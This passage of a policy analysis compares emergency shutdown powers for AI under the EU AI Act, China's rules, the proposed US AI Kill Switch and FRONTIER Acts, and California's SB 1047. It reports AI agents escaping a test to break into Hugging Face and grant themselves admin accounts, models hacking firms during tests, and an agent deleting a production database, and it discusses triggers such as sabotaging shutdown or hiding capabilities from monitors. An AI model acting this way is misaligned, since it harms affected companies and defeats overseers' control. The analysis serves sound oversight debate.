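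The duties will not cover systems already on the market on the relevant date, or new units of the same model, unless the design changes significantly. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling the same version for years without a stop button. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

| Part of the AI Act | Position in early December 2026 |
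|---|---|
| Stop button and human oversight (Article 14) | Not yet in force |
| Automatic logs and six-month retention (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Not yet in force |
| Deployers' duty to suspend use (Article 26) | Not yet in force |
| Incident reports for high-risk systems (Article 73) | In force since 2 August 2026, but probably with no effect yet |
| National powers to restrict, withdraw or recall (Article 79) | In force since 2 August 2026, on limited grounds |
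| Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models (Articles 91 to 93) | In force since 2 August 2026 |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for incident reporting, but this duty covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify them. A separate duty to report serious incidents already applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models.

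### How a country takes an AI system off its market

Market surveillance authorities are the national bodies that remove dangerous products from sale. *Article 79* gives them a procedure for AI systems:

1. An authority with sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights evaluates whether it complies with the Act.
2. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within a set period of at most 15 working days.
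3. If the company fails to act, the authority prohibits or restricts the system in its own country, or has it withdrawn or recalled, and notifies the Commission and the other member states.
4. They have three months to object, or 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's outright bans. Without an objection, the measure counts as justified.

The national measure already applies during the three months, so they do not delay the stop. The evaluation can delay it, because Article 79 sets no deadline for that step. The authority can allow fewer than 15 working days, but if it allowed all 15, three weeks would pass before it could impose a stop. In the first example of the earlier formula, the provider detected misuse on day 40 and the misuse would have ended by itself on day 60, so a stop three weeks after detection, on day 61, would have prevented nothing.

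An authority also has little to enforce at the moment. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* lists the grounds an authority can give when notifying other countries. Two depend on the high-risk requirements or the standards for meeting them. The others are breaches of the outright bans, such as the one on AI that manipulates people in harmful ways, and of the transparency rules, such as telling people they are talking to a machine. An authority could use the procedure today against a manipulative chatbot, but not against a hiring tool for lacking a stop button.

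Since 2 December 2026, the outright bans have also covered AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. This includes systems not designed for this purpose if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. When Grok produced sexualised pictures in January, the Commission had to investigate X under another law, the Digital Services Act, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

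### The AI Office and the best-known chatbots

National authorities cannot use this procedure against ChatGPT or Grok. The Omnibus put the AI Office, part of the Commission, in sole charge of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and of AI built into very large online platforms such as X. A national authority that wants one of these systems stopped under the AI Act has to ask the AI Office, which has up to four months to say whether it will act.

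The AI Office could answer a request the same day, and it can open a case without one. But an authority that needed to act quickly would do better to use data protection law. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data just ten days after a leak.

Once it takes a case, the AI Office can restrict a system or order its withdrawal or recall. It can demand access to the system and require the company to keep all the data and documents needed for the inquiry. If a company refuses to comply, the AI Office can fine it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

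The AI Office can also close a case by making the company's promises legally binding. It may reopen the case if the facts change materially, the company breaks its promises, or the information the company provided proves false or incomplete. It must publish the decision, and the company can challenge it in the EU's Court of Justice. The US letter that lifted the controls on Fable 5 also relied on promises, but it set no criteria for reimposing the controls.

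### Powers over the models themselves

Different companies can build many systems on one general-purpose model, so the Commission has separate powers over the model. It can demand documents and information under Article 91, and test the model under Article 92, with access to its source code if necessary. Under Article 93, it can request that the provider reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that refuses such a request up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

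The Commission can request measures against a systemic risk, meaning one serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, only after it has evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawal requires only that a request be necessary and appropriate. On the wording alone, the Commission could therefore ask for a model to be withdrawn sooner than it could ask for a safer version.

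The European Commission is unlikely to start by requesting that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the Commission, describes technical discussions with providers as the "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where those discussions are not enough. No such request appears to have become public by early December 2026.

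Articles 91 to 93 also do not explicitly let the Commission order a model provider to preserve data, a power the AI Office has over chatbots. The Commission can request records, but a provider that deletes prompts after 30 days may have nothing left by the time the request arrives. For ChatGPT or Claude, the AI Office could use its power over the chatbot instead. The gap matters more for models that other companies have built into their own products.

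Withdrawal from the market would also not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, because OpenAI was running them internally. The Commission gained its full enforcement powers over model providers about three weeks after the breach. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, as saying that Europe's response had been "silence".

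The AI Office may struggle to respond faster next time. It had 145 staff in July, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the organisation Pour Demain to have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, suggests concentrating the existing staff on the few companies with the most capable models.

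### Withdrawing a model that people have already downloaded

The Act defines withdrawal as any measure meant to keep an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall goes further and is meant to return the system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it. Both definitions refer to AI systems, but Article 93 uses the same terms for models.

The provider of a hosted model can withdraw or recall it by closing access. For an open-weight model, withdrawal means deleting the files from the developer's website and asking others that host them to do the same. This makes the model harder to find, but anyone who has a copy can still run it or pass it on. A recall would require the developer to disable copies that it cannot locate. The definition of a recall covers measures *aiming* at that result, so a developer could perhaps comply by publishing a warning and asking people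 to delete their copies, even though most copies might keep running.

Authorities have a better chance with businesses that use the model, because they can find a bank or hospital and order it to stop using a particular system. Someone with a copy on a laptop at home is much harder to reach, since the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The Omnibus's explanation of the ban on intimate images reflects part of this problem. Developers are expected to correct known misuse only as far as is reasonable given how they released the system, for example as open source.

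### China's duties to stop, record and report

China's main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to research or internal use, so they would not have covered OpenAI's internal tests either.

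Under Article 14, a provider that discovers unlawful content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem by retraining the model or by other means, and report to the authorities. A provider that discovers a user breaking the law must warn the user, limit functions, or suspend or end their service. It must also keep the relevant records and report the matter. An earlier draft gave providers three months to retrain a model so that it would not produce the same content again, but the final version dropped that deadline.

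China's duty to report unlawful activity does not require harm to be imminent. Under a similar rule, banning the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account without telling the police would have been hard for OpenAI to justify, if the conversations counted as unlawful activity. Such a rule would also send the authorities many more reports about people who were never going to hurt anyone.

A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024 recommends that providers take measures such as suspending service to a user who enters unlawful or harmful material three times in a row or five times in one day. This is close to a circuit breaker for individual users. The numerical threshold makes the suspension fast and predictable, but the software still has to identify harmful material correctly.

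Several Chinese rules require companies to keep records. The 2023 measures require records of unlawful use but forbid companies to illegally keep prompts and usage records that can identify a user. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep logs for at least six months, though the logs need not include conversations. Since September 2025, a provider that gives a user AI-generated material without a visible label has had to keep that user's details for at least six months.

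When a provider breaks the rules and no other law sets the penalty, Article 21 of China's interim measures lets officials warn the provider and set a deadline for correction. They can order it to suspend the service if it refuses or the case is serious. If a foreign service breaks the rules, Article 20 has the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) tell other organisations to take technical measures against it, which in practice can mean blocking it.

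China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published under the CAC's guidance in September 2025, also calls for emergency cut-offs so that people can intervene quickly in extreme situations. It does not bind companies. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, provides for stronger monitoring of AI risks but does not separately require a kill switch for AI models.

Chinese authorities have used their existing powers widely, though mostly in campaigns against many small products. In June 2025 the CAC reported that the first phase of one campaign had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed 960,000 pieces of content and acted against 3,700 accounts. The campaign's targets included apps that digitally undress people in photographs. The EU banned such apps 18 months later.

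That same month, several large Chinese chatbots stopped answering questions about photographs during the national university entrance exam, so that candidates could not get answers by photographing the questions. The function returned after the exam. It isn't clear whether officials ordered the restriction. It was much narrower than shutting down the chatbots, and everyone knew when it would end.

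### Speed and its price

The two systems differ most in what can trigger a stop and in who can question it afterwards.

| | EU AI Act | China's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A breach by a system that endangers health, safety or rights; separate powers over general-purpose models | Unlawful output or use, including political content |
| Speed | Up to 15 working days for a company to correct a system, after an evaluation with no deadline | Providers must act promptly; officials set the deadline for corrections |
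| Records | Six-month logs for high-risk systems from December 2027; the AI Office can already order companies to keep data | Records of unlawful use, and network logs for at least six months |
| Appeal | A hearing, then national courts or the Court of Justice | An administrative review or a lawsuit under general law |
| Return | After correction, or on binding commitments | After correction, with no detailed public test |

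The EU is often criticized as slow, and three years after China's rules took effect, nobody in the EU yet has to build the AI Act's stop button. But part of the delay in individual cases gives companies a chance to respond. EU product law normally allows them at least ten working days before an authority acts against them, and a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024) extends these procedural rights to providers of general-purpose models. In urgent cases, authorities can act without waiting, but must then hear the company and review the measure promptly afterwards. Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw its models in June and no comparable right to a later review.

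In China, the main objection is to what the authorities count as harmful. The 2023 measures address terrorism and child safety, concerns that most governments share, but they also ban content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines social stability. DeepSeek's chatbot refuses to discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The company's duty to stop output and report unlawful use covers political speech as well as fraud or malicious code, and users have no simple way to find out what the company reported.

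A Chinese company can ask for an administrative review within 60 days or generally sue within six months, but neither normally suspends the order. Chinese courts also offer much weaker protection than EU courts in politically sensitive cases. This makes it easier to stop a service quickly, whether it is dangerous or has embarrassed the government. The CAC's campaign totals do not separate these cases, so they are poor evidence of how much harm the powers have prevented.

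## The proposed US AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no emergency power written for AI models, which is why the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would create one by requiring the largest AI companies to keep a working way to stop their models and letting the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the bill in the House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

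Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends in early January; otherwise he would have to reintroduce it. It might do better in the new term, because Democrats will control the House and on 18 November they elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post there.

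### Which companies it covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. The Secretary would calculate this at current US cloud prices, regardless of what the company paid. A model whose computing power would cost $120 million at today's prices would drop below the threshold if those prices fell by a fifth.

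The company must also offer the system to others, for example through an API or a hosted service, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts towards that total. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Nikki Bhargava, a technology lawyer at Reed Smith, notes that the bill also covers companies whose products incorporate such a model. Most state AI safety laws cover only developers. She expects the revenue threshold to exclude ordinary businesses that only use these products. A cloud company that sells access to another developer's model could be covered if it earned enough from those sales. This would help with copies that the developer can't switch off itself.

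The revenue test may have a serious flaw because it counts revenue "from such technology" in the previous year. If this phrase means the particular model, every new model starts outside the law because it earned nothing the year before. Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026, so the law would not have required Anthropic to be able to stop it until at least January 2027. If the phrase means all of a company's large models, sales of older Claude models would probably have brought Fable 5 under the law from its first day.

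The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that would write the rules, could settle this. It would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year after that. For each update, it would consider what the systems can do, how companies release their weights, and the burden on small businesses.

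### What a company would have to be able to do

CISA would also have 90 days to require each company to maintain the ability to:

- stop inference
- end users' access
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the Secretary considers a risk
- shut the system down

The bill doesn't explain how shutting a system down differs from stopping inference. The third ability, suspending a pattern of use, is the most useful for everyday misuse, because a company could block a known jailbreak across all accounts without interrupting other users. The risk can be an ordinary breach of the law or of the company's terms, so the company would need this ability for misuse far short of a catastrophe.

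The press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) also describes the bill as providing a graduated response, from a slowdown to a full shutdown. But the bill only requires CISA to *consider* making companies able to slow a model down, disable one of its capabilities, or move the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version, and CISA could decide to require none of these.

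The bill also does not require companies to practise a shutdown. In July, OpenAI needed ten days to find and stop every version of one family of research models, on servers it controlled. A yearly drill would reveal such delays before an emergency. CISA would have to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, but only after 180 days, three months after the mandatory rules are due.

### What would allow the government to step in

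The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that one of four "covered incidents" had occurred:

1. Someone or something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. The system did something that its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
3. The system hid a capability, an intention or an action from whatever was monitoring it or meant to shut it down.
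4. The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second requires harm. An agent that switched off its own monitoring would qualify before it had damaged anything, which is sensible because by the time it caused damage, it might be too late to stop it.

But the bill would let officials issue an order only after one of the four incidents had occurred. They could not issue one beforehand, even with strong evidence that a model was about to help someone release a pathogen. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports the bill, said it would let the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The text mentions a credible risk only in the list of graduated measures that CISA must consider, not in the power to issue an order.

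The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence first, but would not need their agreement. The order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. After that, the process would run as follows:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Company reports the incident | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
| Company preserves weights and telemetry, notifies operators and users, and confirms that it has obeyed | As soon as practicable after an order |
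| Homeland Security verifies compliance, for example by audit or inspection | None |
| Secretary reports to Congress on the incident, the decision and the actions ordered | None |
| Company asks the Secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order |
| Secretary decides | Five days after the request, and silence counts as a refusal |
| Company asks the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order | 60 days after the order |
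| The order ends | None |

A request for reconsideration does not pause the order, so the model could be offline for a week while the company waits for an answer, and it might not get one. The bill doesn't prevent the company from going to court sooner or the court from pausing the order. It gives customers no right to challenge an order, so a business like Legion LegalTech, which sued over the loss of Fable 5, would have to rely on other laws.

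The last row shows the largest omission. An order would have no end date, and the bill does not say what a company must fix or prove before its model can return. An official could leave a model offline without ever deciding to, by not lifting the order.

A company that violated the Act would face a penalty of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order, after notice and a chance for a hearing. For a company that earned $500 million a year from its model, the higher penalty would equal a year of that revenue after 25 days. The bill also excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. As worded, this exception also covers emergency orders, so a company whose neglected switch failed when the government needed it might not be in violation if it repaired the switch within those 30 days.

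### Three test cases

| Case | Is it a covered incident? | What the bill would achieve |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses a hosted AI agent to steal $5 million from small businesses | Probably not | The provider must be able to suspend the account, but not to do so |
| Agents escape from their developer's own test and break into another company | Disputed | An order only if officials read the testing exclusion narrowly |
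| Someone runs a stolen or downloaded copy | It depends on how the copy got out | An order stops the developer's servers, not the copy |

In the first case, the damage is too small for the second kind of incident. The criminal lies about the purpose of the work, but the agent hides nothing, and nobody interferes with a shutdown. Whether it counts as a loss of control depends on the meaning of "operator", which the bill does not define. If the criminal is the operator, the agent is pursuing the goal its operator intended. If the criminal is only a user, the agent has a goal that the developer never intended, and almost every successful jailbreak would count as a loss of control. A court would probably reject that reading because the model is still following instructions.

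The provider would then have no duty to report the theft either. An emergency power seems excessive for one fraudster, whom the provider can ban and the police can arrest. But the Act would also exclude much more serious misuse, such as the 2025 spying campaign that used Claude, as long as the damage stays below $100 million and fewer than ten people die.

The second case resembles the Hugging Face breach, but the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Some exclusion is necessary because safety researchers deliberately tempt models to resist shutdown, and they would otherwise have to report their successful experiments to the government. However, the bill does not specify when a test ends. It defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so officials could argue that the test was over once the agents reached the internet. OpenAI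 could reply that the agents were still working on the test's questions when they broke in. The bill also does not define "other structured testing".

The law may also exclude models that companies use only internally. Broadband Breakfast points out that it would cover systems offered to outsiders, whereas OpenAI had not released the research model that did most of the hacking. As with the revenue test, this depends on what "such technology" means. If it means one particular model, the law would not cover internal models. A company is likely to use its most capable model internally before selling it, so the law would then leave out the systems that most need a switch.

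The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) has since cited further cases in support of the bill, in which Anthropic and Meta models hacked other companies during cybersecurity tests. These cases face the same exclusion. Congress could fix most of this problem by excluding only conduct that stays inside the test environment and by explicitly naming internal models.

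In the third case, the Secretary could order the developer to stop only what it controls, whether the model copied its own weights to an outside server or people stole them. The bill lists the model's copying as a form of loss of control, because the model would have gained unauthorised access to the weights, but not the theft. The thieves would not be a covered company unless they sold access to the model and earned $500 million from it.

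Lieu said in the same interview that the bill, as written, would not affect open-weight models. That is true of private copies, but the bill has no general exemption for open weights. It could therefore cover a company's own service if the company earned $500 million from hosting such a model.

### No duty to keep records beforehand

After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and "telemetry". Keeping the weights would let investigators test the version that misbehaved, even if the company had since retrained the model. Telemetry usually means data that software automatically records about its own operation, such as the time of each request and any errors. The bill does not define the word, so a company could argue that it excludes prompts and answers, which investigators often need most.

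A larger problem is that the company has to preserve only what it still has. The bill doesn't expressly require it to keep usage records before an order. If a customer had zero data retention, the provider might have no prompts or answers to preserve. The bill would let the Secretary demand documents and testimony, but a subpoena can't recover deleted text.

The reporting deadline makes this worse. Suppose a company deletes its records after 30 days. An agent begins to misbehave on day 0, and the company notices on day 40, when it still has the records from day 10 onwards. If it takes the full 15 days to report the incident and the order comes on day 55, the records from before day 25 are gone. The company would have lost 15 days of evidence after learning of the incident, without breaking the Act.

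A small amendment would solve that part by starting the duty to preserve records when the company learns of an incident. Investigators would still lack the first ten days of records in this example. Keeping those would require a general retention period, and the business customers who resisted Anthropic's 30-day rule would no doubt resist one imposed by law.

The sponsors say they want to preserve forensic records "so we actually learn from failures", but the process in the bill does little to make that happen. The government's audit checks whether the company obeyed the order, and the report to Congress covers the incident and the government's response. Neither has to establish what caused the incident. The company also has no duty to warn the people its model has harmed, although in the Australian Medicare case only an earlier warning could still have helped.

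### The case for the bill

Supporters argue first that no law guarantees that a company can stop its own model, a point Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI makes in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A commercial interest in controlling its systems does not ensure that a company can stop them. Knight Capital had that interest but no procedure for disconnecting a faulty router. A legal duty would require companies to build the switch and maintain it even in years when nothing went wrong.

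In *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*, Lieu (2026) argues that the government will act in an emergency whether or not Congress has prepared for one. Like Rasser, he complains that officials in June had no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," he writes. He also compares the proposed power with existing recalls of contaminated food, dangerous toys and defective cars.

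His argument about June is persuasive. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's similar complaint that Washington has enormous power over advanced AI and no coherent standard for using it. Yet the bill might not have changed what happened to Anthropic. No public evidence showed that anyone had used Amazon's bypass in a real attack, so officials would have struggled to identify a covered incident. The bill also leaves the Commerce Department's other powers in place, so officials who could not meet its conditions could still try another export control letter.

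The comparison with recalls is incomplete because Lieu's bill covers taking the model away but leaves the repair to be negotiated. A car recall normally ends with a repair, after which the owner gets the car back.

Another argument is that a reliable switch could speed up the use of AI. Mark Beall, who runs the AI Policy Network, expects developers who can monitor and stop their agents to win customers in riskier markets. Bhargava says that businesses are already asking AI suppliers for such controls in their contracts. These requests are good evidence that customers want a switch of their own, but weaker evidence on whether they want the Secretary of Homeland Security to have one.

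The sponsors' polling has the same weakness. They cite an AI Policy Institute survey in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to keep a shutdown capability. That is the less controversial half of the bill, and a voter could easily support it while opposing a cabinet secretary's power to decide when OpenAI must stop its models.

### A switch as a target

*An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026) argues that a switch would bring new dangers to critical infrastructure without solving the problem its supporters worry about. An attacker who gained control of it could remove, in one step, a model that thousands of organisations depended on. The article, whose writers describe themselves as lawyers and technologists, instead favours rigorous testing, security by design and systems that can withstand failures.

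This danger depends on how the switch is built. In 2024, the think tank CNAS proposed that AI chips should stop working without a valid authorisation. Slashdot describes a similar plan, in which a regulator could renew a chip's licence remotely. According to Slashdot, the plan itself warns that a bad implementation could attract cybercriminals. In such a system, one stolen key might disable chips in many companies at once.

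Under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, the government would send a shutdown order and the company's own staff would carry it out. Providers already have controls that can stop their servers, and attackers already have reason to target them. The bill would add to that danger only if companies responded by connecting everything to a single button that one person can press, which it does not require. Companies could instead require two people to approve a full shutdown, which would delay it by a few minutes.

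A forged order may be the more realistic threat. A company facing penalties of $20 million a day has good reason to obey quickly, and the bill includes no way to check that an order is genuine. CISA could set one up fairly easily, using named contacts and a call back to a known number.

The *Examiner* article also treats a scenario in which an AI changes the passwords on its servers and locks out its controllers as science fiction. This scenario is less far-fetched since OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights over an internal package store and created accounts for themselves. That example strengthens the case for having a switch, but it also means that an ordinary one might fail. The bill requires a shutdown capability but does not specify that it must work against a model that resists.

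### Hospitals and power systems

Another objection is that an order could shut down a model that hospitals or grid operators rely on. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the same concern for businesses whose work depends on an affected model.

The bill only partly addresses the harm that a shutdown could cause. When CISA writes its rules, it must consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and it can require companies to be able to switch customers to a backup or an earlier version. Anthropic's use of Opus 4.8 to answer Fable 5's blocked requests suggests that this could work well. But when the Secretary issues an order, the bill only requires the response to match the nature and immediacy of the incident, and doesn't require anyone to weigh the harm from the shutdown itself.

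Lieu describes the approach as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". To make that a rule, Congress could write it into the section on orders and add that approved hospitals and utilities should keep limited access wherever this is safe. Companies would have to identify those customers in advance. The bill doesn't require companies to notify users until after the order, when a hospital with no backup can do little in response.

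Customers have some responsibility too. A power company with no plan for losing its AI supplier is also vulnerable to an ordinary cloud failure, which is far more likely than a government order. The bill's opponents are right about the harm, but the resilience they recommend would reduce it.

### Abuse and vague triggers

Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, a commentary for the conservative website Townhall, overstates the government's power by claiming that it could shut down AI "on a whim". The Secretary must determine that an incident occurred, and a court can review the decision. The fear of political misuse is still reasonable, because a shutdown order would be a powerful way for a government to punish an AI company. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* reports that a federal judge found the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic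 to be likely unlawful retaliation for its speech, though the courts have divided over the dispute.

The bill's definitions give the government a lot of discretion. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that proposals for AI kill switches leave it "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. H.R. 9917 names the Secretary as the person who would use the switch. It is less clear about what would be shut off, since an order could cover one model or every product that contains it, and it is vaguest about when a shutdown would be justified.

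Lieu's own article gives the example of an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April while trying to fix a mismatch in login credentials. The agent later wrote that it should have asked first. The operator presumably did not intend the deletion. The definition of loss of control, read literally, could cover this incident if the agent ran on a large enough model, even though a backup might have restored everything. Agents often take smaller unintended actions of this kind, so a Secretary looking for a covered incident could probably find one at any major provider.

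The proportionality requirement would help a company in court, but the company's model would be offline during the case. The Secretary would not have to give the company written reasons, and the bill does not assign the burden of proof. Nonpublic information that the company submitted would be exempt from freedom of information requests. This would protect trade secrets and security details but make it harder for the public to judge whether an order was made in good faith.

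Supporters could fairly answer that a narrow list of triggers would miss dangers nobody has thought of yet. The current text uses the same broad definition for reports and shutdowns. It would be better to keep that definition for reports, where a mistake creates some paperwork for a company, and to require serious actual or imminent harm for a shutdown.

### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

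A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), deals mostly with what happens before an emergency. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on the same day as Lieu's bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows that the House sent the bill to its commerce and science committees.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow it. The auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other, apart from the fee. The largest developers would also need a licensed organisation to assess whether their precautions were good enough. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter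 to the Commerce Secretary.

Developers would have to report "critical safety incidents", such as theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model. The definition excludes deception that an evaluation was designed to elicit, but it has no general exclusion for tests. An escape like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach would therefore be much easier to classify as an incident under this bill than under Lieu's.

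Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act has a kill switch of its own, with several of the limits that Lieu's bill lacks:

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Trigger | A covered incident that has occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk, involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
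| Internal models | Unclear | Included |
| How long the order lasts | No limit | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, renewable on a fresh finding |
| Conditions for return | None | Stated in the order, which ends once the developer meets them |
| Burden of proof | Not stated | On the Secretary, at an expedited hearing |
| Highest daily penalty | $20 million | $10 million for each violation |

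The FRONTIER Act would let officials act before harm occurs, but only to prevent a much larger harm. Its emergency power would also be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, which should rule out another improvised export order on that ground. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, it would be unclear whether this exclusivity clause also blocked some of the orders that Lieu wants Homeland Security to issue.

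The Act's audits would not by themselves solve the problem of missing records. Auditors would check whether a developer follows its plan, which must cover incident response but need not set a minimum time for keeping prompts and answers. A good auditor might criticise a company that could not investigate its own incidents, but the company would still choose how long to keep the data.

Anthropic's draft bill would require more proof before a shutdown. The company had been circulating the confidential draft in Congress before Politico published it on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

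Requiring the government to get a court order first would be the strongest protection against political abuse, and Anthropic has an obvious reason to want that after the events of June. On the public evidence, the government would probably have failed to persuade a judge that Amazon's findings showed an imminent catastrophe. But officials often have little proof in the first hours of a real emergency. A judge can issue a temporary order within a day, but that is slow when an agent is moving through a hospital's network. Congress could instead let a government order take effect immediately and expire after a few days unless a judge confirmed it.

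The bills' chances of passing may depend more on whether they override state law than on any of these details. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from adding new duties on AI companies in the areas it covers, and Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu would reject a federal law that prevented states from going further. On 19 November, Trahan's office published a summary of a revised bill that would keep state laws offering more protection, but no new bill text has followed. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, but the company called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Lieu is drafting a separate bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure, which could supply some of the oversight that his kill switch bill leaves out.

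## Shutdown proposals in California and the United Kingdom

California and the United Kingdom have both considered an emergency shutdown power for AI. California's proposals concern the companies that develop the models. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) counts 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies in the state. Britain relies largely on American models but has many data centres, and in June 2026 a group of MPs proposed an amendment that would have let a minister shut them down. California has not yet enacted its latest proposals, and the British amendment never came to a vote in the House of Commons.

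### SB 1047 and the full shutdown

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", according to the bill's text on LegiPlex.

The final version of the California bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training, the model itself and any modified versions, but only where the developer controlled them. It also required the developer to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The federal AI Kill Switch Act does not require the official who orders a shutdown to consider this.

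The bill's first definition of a shutdown did not make clear whose copies of a model it covered. Open-weight developers feared that it included copies other people had downloaded. Since developers cannot switch those off, that reading would have made it illegal to publish the weights of a large model. Wiener narrowed the definition that summer, but critics kept raising the objection. In August, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that might disappear, although by then the bill would not have affected the copies on their own computers.

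Open-weight developers still had a reason to worry, because another part of the bill required them to take reasonable care that modified versions of their models did not cause catastrophic harm. They could easily have complied in full with the shutdown duty by stopping their own servers, even if thousands of downloaded copies kept running.

SB 1047 would also have required data centre operators to be able to shut down whatever a customer was using to train or run models, if that customer had bought enough computing power to train a covered model. Operators would have had to record when such a customer connected and from which internet addresses. California considered both kinds of shutdown two years before the British amendment.

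Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, arguing that it would curtail innovation, CalMatters reported. He also objected that it covered models based on their size and cost rather than their use. He argued that the law might miss a small model used for medical decisions while covering a large one doing trivial work, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. He did not single out the shutdown requirement.

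His point about size has held up fairly well, as the false police tip from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, showed. But that is a reason to extend a shutdown duty to smaller models, and it only weakly supports exempting the largest.

### SB 53 chose disclosure

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts that included Li, and SB 53 followed from their June 2025 report. In an analysis, the California State Assembly described the bill as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

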